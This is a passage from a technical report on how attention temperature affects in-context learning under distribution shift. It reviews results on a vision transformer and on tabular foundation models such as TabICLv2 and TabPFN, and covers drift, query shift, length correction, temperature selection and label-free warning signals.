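Changing the temperature in one group of attention heads at a time could help explain the gain on SciQ. If flattening attention only in the induction heads reproduces the gain, the model was probably copying wrong labels. If the gain comes from the function vector heads, flatter attention is more likely to be changing what the model infers about the task.

### Flatter attention in image recognition

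In *Attention Temperature Matters in ViT-Based Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens and adds one extra token to represent the whole image. They trained it on everyday photographs and tested it on satellite photographs, chest X-rays, and images of crop diseases and skin lesions.

In each test, the model received one or five labelled images from each of five classes, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. It averaged the vectors for each class and assigned a new image to the class with the nearest average. Zou and colleagues multiply the attention scores by their temperature instead of dividing by it, so their value of 0.3 corresponds to τ = 3.3 here, and their value of 0 gives completely uniform attention.

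With one labelled image per class, making attention uniform in the last of the 12 blocks had these effects on accuracy:

| Images | Original attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 92.59% | 89.53% |
| Crop diseases | 79.10% | 80.73% |
| Satellite photographs | 73.17% | 74.59% |
| Skin lesions | 32.54% | 32.04% |
| Chest X-rays | 22.47% | 22.64% |

Uniform attention, which averages the tokens, lowered the score by three points on familiar images but raised the average across the four unfamiliar sets by 0.7 points, from 51.82% with the original attention to 52.50%. Skipping this attention step and using the vectors from just before it gave an average of 51.99% on the unfamiliar sets. The original attention step was therefore slightly harmful on those sets, but averaging the tokens was better than skipping the step.

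Zou and colleagues attribute the gain to faults in the original attention. On unfamiliar images, it tended to concentrate on the extra token instead of the image, or to spread over irrelevant regions. Uniform attention at least collects information from the whole image. This explains the benefit well when attention is concentrated on the extra token, but less convincingly when attention is already too scattered, since flattening scatters it further.

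Zou and colleagues' full test-time adjustment raised average accuracy with five labelled images per class from 63.53% to 64.53%. It combined a temperature of τ = 3.3 in the first two blocks with the removal of all attention to the extra token in later blocks, so the temperature may not account for the whole gain. Most of the improvement came from skin lesions, where accuracy rose from 45.72% to 49.12%. Accuracy on the other three datasets rose by 0.11 to 0.24 percentage points, less than the reported margins of error.

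Changing the training helped more. Training on everyday photographs with an 80% chance of uniform attention in each block gave an average accuracy of 66.00% without the test-time adjustment and 66.62% with it. Always using uniform attention gave 65.16%, so the learned attention still contained useful information.

This model applies attention only between the patches of a single image, so labelled examples do not attend to one another. Each example counts equally in its class average. The result is therefore evidence that flatter attention can help a model process unfamiliar inputs, but not that it helps a model combine the examples in a prompt. The Llama 2 experiment did not test whether flatter attention helps with unfamiliar inputs.

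### Tests on current models

No one appears to have independently replicated the Llama 2 result, or published a test of attention temperature on a recent frontier model with wrong or out-of-domain examples. Demir and Doğan cite earlier work that adjusted attention temperature in translation, summarisation and image recognition, but none of it examines in-context learning under distribution shift. Newer work on attention temperature in language models largely concerns long prompts. For example, *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen et al., 2026) analyses YaRN and Qwen.

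Results on Llama 2 are weak evidence about current systems. A newer model may be better at using its own knowledge to recognise a wrong label, which would leave fewer errors for a temperature change to correct. However, *Lost in the Noise* shows that misleading context can still cause failures when models reason step by step.

Users of hosted models generally can't change the attention temperature, because the services accept a prompt and sometimes a sampling temperature but don't usually give access to the attention inside the network. The change is easy in models with public weights. In a model like Llama 2, dividing the matrices that produce the query vectors by τ divides every attention score by τ. Some newer models normalise their query vectors, so the division has to come after the normalisation. One run of the Llama 2 experiment took a few hours on a single graphics processor, so repeating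 it on a newer open model of similar size would be inexpensive.

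## In-context predictors in use outside their training data

People usually make predictions from a table, such as patient records or loan applications, by training a new model on it. Tabular foundation models instead use in-context learning, with the labelled rows as context examples and each new row as a query. Their weights stay the same for every table, so they must also work when new rows differ from the labelled ones.

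### One model for many tables

*TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model learns from synthetic data. A program draws a random graph of causes and effects, assigns random functions to its links and passes random numbers through it. Some of the resulting values become the columns of a table, and one becomes the label. The model is given the labels of some rows and learns to predict the rest. Training ends after about 35 million such tables. A user then supplies a labelled table and some new rows, and the model predicts the labels of the new rows.

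Training on random tables teaches the model to approximate Bayesian prediction:

$$p(y\mid x, D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

Here $D$ is the labelled table, $x$ is a new row, $y$ is its label, and θ is a process that could have generated the data. The same θ appears in both factors because the labelled and unlabelled rows of each training table come from the same process. Ordinary training therefore includes no examples of a shift between labelled and unlabelled rows.

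Qu and colleagues' TabICLv2, without any tuning, did better than heavily tuned gradient-boosted trees on two benchmarks, one with 51 datasets and the other with 300. Boosted trees, long the standard method for tables, add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Qu and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work.

A difference between the labelled table and the new rows is a query shift. Changes that affect both can matter less, because these models usually rescale each column using the labelled rows. Converting a column from metres to centimetres in both then makes no difference, but if only the new rows are in centimetres, their values will be 100 times too large.

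### Data that drift over time

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) added drift to the synthetic training tables. Every row has a date, and a second random graph uses the date to change some of the links in the graph that generates the table. A model trained on such tables can learn to continue a trend beyond the last labelled date.

They tested it on ten real datasets, with rows from before a chosen date as context and later rows as queries. They tuned the comparison methods for up to 20 minutes each, except for the ordinary TabPFN, an earlier model of the same type that needs no tuning. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The table gives each method's best result on the later rows, across several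 ways of supplying the dates and the context.

| Method | ROC AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.822 | 0.062 |
| Ordinary TabPFN | 0.820 | 0.083 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.796 | 0.161 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.795 | 0.147 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.778 | 0.133 |
| Neural network trained on each dataset | 0.719 | 0.230 |

Ordinary TabPFN, which was not trained on drift, ranked cases better than the boosted trees and almost as well as the specialised model. Training on drift mainly improved calibration and accuracy, with accuracy reaching 73.6%, compared with 71.2% for the best alternative. The gain was much larger on eight synthetic datasets, where ROC AUC rose from 0.749 to 0.844. Helli and colleagues attribute this larger gain partly to stronger drift in the synthetic data and partly to real drift being harder to extrapolate. Their confidence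 intervals reflect variation between training runs, not the choice of datasets, so small differences across ten datasets are weak evidence.

A simple response to drift is to use only the most recent labelled period as context. For ordinary TabPFN without dates, this raised the F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) from 0.467 to 0.574 on the synthetic datasets, but lowered it from 0.668 to 0.637 on the real ones. Discarding old rows helps only if the drift in them harms predictions more than having fewer examples does.

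Training on drift may not help with other shifts. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested the specialised model on 14 datasets that include changes of domain and subgroup. The model did not close the gap between matched and shifted data, and they report that accuracy on the shifted rows fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

### Data from other places and populations

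Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models on three datasets in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*. On the largest dataset, the models used labelled rows from other regions to predict whether people in the southern United States had voted. Two of the nine were left out of this test because they required too much computation. The other tasks were to predict high lead levels in children's blood, with a shift in household poverty, and whether home loans were repaid, with a shift in how common each outcome was.

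ROC AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, with the largest losses on the lead data and the smallest on voting. Loza and colleagues write that every model got worse on every dataset, but they also mention a few slight improvements. They did not run boosted trees on the same data, so their results don't show which method is more robust. ROC AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases. If an outcome becomes more common, the ranking can remain good while the predicted probabilities become wrong.

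Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, directly tested query shift on six datasets of gut bacteria, where each column is a species and each row gives their relative abundances. They left the labelled rows unchanged and altered the new rows by removing common species, turning small values into zeros or filling zeros with plausible values. They did not directly alter the species most useful for diagnosis.

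All three changes lowered accuracy, and adding zeros lowered it the most. Adding zeros also hurt the in-context models more than it hurt a random forest, a classical method that averages many decision trees. However, Perciballi and colleagues rescaled each altered row to keep its total constant, which also changed the values of the protected species. If the removed species made up half of a sample, for instance, the remaining values would double. Part of the loss of accuracy may therefore come from the change of scale.

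Columns can also differ between the labelled and new rows. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a benchmark for this kind of shift, on which TabPFN v2 was among the models of limited use.

Many of these losses are much smaller than the failures of the straight-line transformers would suggest. There are several likely reasons:

- The synthetic training tables cover many kinds of function, and the models rescale the columns.
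- Real shifts often leave the old and new rows overlapping, whereas the straight-line tests used coefficients up to ten times the training range.
- A classifier can be right even when its internal estimate has the wrong size, as long as the estimate falls on the correct side of the boundary.

TabICLv2 is also more robust to label noise than tree-based methods, according to Qu and colleagues. It did better than untuned classical methods when given only 16 labelled rows, far fewer than in its training.

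But some losses are large. Across the 14 datasets of Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 9.4 points to a loss of 83.5. High accuracy on matched data therefore does not show that a model will work at another hospital or in a later year. Such accuracy may still help in choosing between models, because in the tests by Loza and colleagues, models that did better on matched data also tended to do better after the shift. An evaluation for a particular use should test the model under the shift expected there, report accuracy before and after the shift, and compare the model with a simpler method given the same labelled rows.

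### A temperature that depends on the number of rows

A larger table gives the model a longer prompt. *TabICL* (2025), which describes the predecessor of TabICLv2, reports training the model on tables of up to 60,000 rows and using it on tables of up to 500,000. At such lengths, softmax may spread attention too thinly to pick out the few relevant rows.

TabICLv2 has a built-in correction for this length shift. It extends Nakanishi's $s\ln n$ rule, with $n$ now the number of labelled rows. Instead of multiplying all the scores in a head by one number, TabICLv2 rescales each entry $q_i$ of the query vector:

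$$\tilde q_i = q_i\; B_i(\ln n)\;\bigl(1+\tanh(g_i(q))\bigr)$$

The functions $B_i$ and $g_i$ are small neural networks trained along with the rest of the model. The first factor depends only on the number of rows. The second depends on the query vector and always lies between 0 and 2. Multiplying every entry of a query vector by 2 would have the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. But the rule can multiply different entries by different factors, so it can also change which row gets the highest score, which a temperature cannot do.

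Qu and colleagues tested the rule on an artificial problem with one relevant labelled row and a growing number of distractors. The models had trained only on tables of 1,024 rows. With 15,000 distractors, the model with the new rule classified all 20 test points correctly. The model without length correction failed, and the model with Nakanishi's simpler rule lost much of its accuracy on the largest tables.

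On 60 real datasets, adding the rule improved the model by about 100 Elo points, meaning it beat the version without the rule in 64% of comparisons. These datasets had at most 2,048 labelled rows, about twice the largest number in training, so the result is only weak evidence about much larger tables.

Training on larger tables seems to matter more than the length rule. With the rule but only the first stage of training, on tables of 1,024 rows, TabICLv2 had an average rank of 14.9 on datasets with more than 10,000 rows, similar to XGBoost at 14.6. A second stage with up to 10,240 rows improved its rank to 5.5, and a third with up to 60,000 rows to 4.7.

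A change in length is unusually easy to correct for because the number of rows is known before the model makes any predictions. The model can learn a rule for correcting it during training, and the user needs no labels from the new setting.

### Choosing and checking a temperature

For most other shifts, the user doesn't know the quantities that the formula of Demir and Doğan requires, and would have to choose the temperature by trial:

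1. Collect labelled rows from the new setting and split them at random into a selection set and a test set. Set aside some labelled rows from the old setting as well.
2. Try temperatures on both sides of 1, for example 0.25, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7, 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 and 4. A sensible place to start is the layers where new rows attend to labelled rows, because other layers combine columns within a row.
3. Choose the temperature with the lowest error on the selection set. Measure its error on the test set and on the rows from the old setting.
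4. Use the selection set in other ways too. Add it to the context at τ = 1, and fit a simple model such as logistic regression or boosted trees to it. Compare all of these on the test set.

The test set has to be fairly large as well as separate from the selection set. Suppose one temperature gives a correct prediction and the other doesn't on 10% of rows. With 200 test rows, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.1/200), or 2.2 percentage points, so a real gain of 2 points could easily go unnoticed. With 2,000 rows, the standard error is 0.7 points.

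The need for labels makes changing the temperature much less appealing. With 2,000 labelled rows from the new setting, a user may be able to train a good model on those rows alone. Even a few labelled rows can be added to the context. Like changing the temperature, this requires no retraining, but it also gives the model information about the new relationship between inputs and labels, which a single temperature value cannot provide. Changing the temperature would still be worthwhile if it improved predictions further after the new rows were in the context.

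A temperature chosen for one shift can also do harm under another. Take the trained layer of linear attention with one input variable and a long prompt. If the variance of the inputs rises from 1 to $a$, its normalised error is $(a/\tau-1)^2$:

| Input variance | Error at τ = 1 | Error at τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0 | 0.44 |
| 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The temperature that removes the error at a variance of 3 makes predictions worse for ordinary and smaller inputs. A user with several kinds of data would need to know which kind had arrived before choosing a temperature.

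### Warning signs without labels

Attention weights and scores are available without labels, so they might be used to detect a shift. One could record the effective context size for rows from the old setting and raise an alarm when the values for new rows are unusual.

However, it is unclear which values should count as a warning. In the straight-line model of Naim and colleagues, attention concentrated as the query moved away from the examples. In the artificial test of TabICLv2, accuracy fell as attention became flatter when no length correction was used. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues assume in a theoretical analysis that attention becomes nearly uniform for very distant rows, which would give all such rows the same prediction. They call this an idealisation, but it is the opposite of what Naim and colleagues measured. An alarm would therefore have to respond to both more concentrated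 and flatter attention.

A large change in one layer's attention may also have little effect on accuracy, so it can wrongly suggest that predictions have got worse. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) made attention between rows uniform in parts of TabICLv2 (equivalent to an infinite temperature there). Across 49 datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points when the change was in the first of 12 blocks of layers, and by 0.2 points when it was in the last. When two neighbouring blocks were changed, the average loss was at most 3.9 points.

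Score statistics have a similar weakness. Demir and Doğan's moment ratio rises with input variance, but one can measure that variance directly.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues compared their own warning method, CALD, with 15 others, none of which uses attention weights. CALD needs labelled rows from the old setting and an unlabelled batch of new rows. It briefly retrains the model's final layers to stay correct on the labelled rows while contradicting the model's original predictions on the new ones. These two aims conflict if the new rows resemble the old ones, which keeps the error on the labelled rows high. If the new rows are very different, the aims interfere less and the error falls further, so an unusually low error serves as the warning.

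They set each method to raise a false alarm on 5% of unshifted batches, and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. Averaging their results over seven harmful and seven harmless shifts gives these alarm rates:

| Warning signal | Harmful shifts | Harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL v2 | 95% | 43% |
| CALD on TabPFN v2.5 | 77% | 53% |
| Low confidence in the predicted class | 95% | 55% |
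| Distance from the nearest known rows | 86% | 86% |

The model's own confidence works as well as the better version of CALD for detecting harmful shifts. CALD raises fewer false alarms, but it still flags nearly half of the harmless shifts. These figures may be optimistic because Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues used known shifted data to choose the learning rate for each dataset, though they report similar average detection with a fixed rate.

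False alarms are common because a shift can be large without being harmful. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues write the change in the error rate as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[(r-1)\,\ell\right]$$

where $r$ is how much more common a case is in the new data than in the old, and $\ell$ is 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose that half of the old rows belong to group A, where the model is wrong 10% of the time, and half to group B, where it is wrong 30% of the time. The overall error is 20%. If group A grows to 80% of the rows, the error falls to 14%, but if group B does, the error rises to 26%. The two shifts are equally large, so a measure of distance alone cannot tell them apart.

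If the inputs keep their old distribution and only the correct labels change (concept shift), the user cannot detect the change from unlabelled rows and needs labels from the new setting. If the true accuracy there is 85%, a random sample of 200 labelled rows estimates it to within about 5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a severe failure but not a drop of 2 or 3 points.
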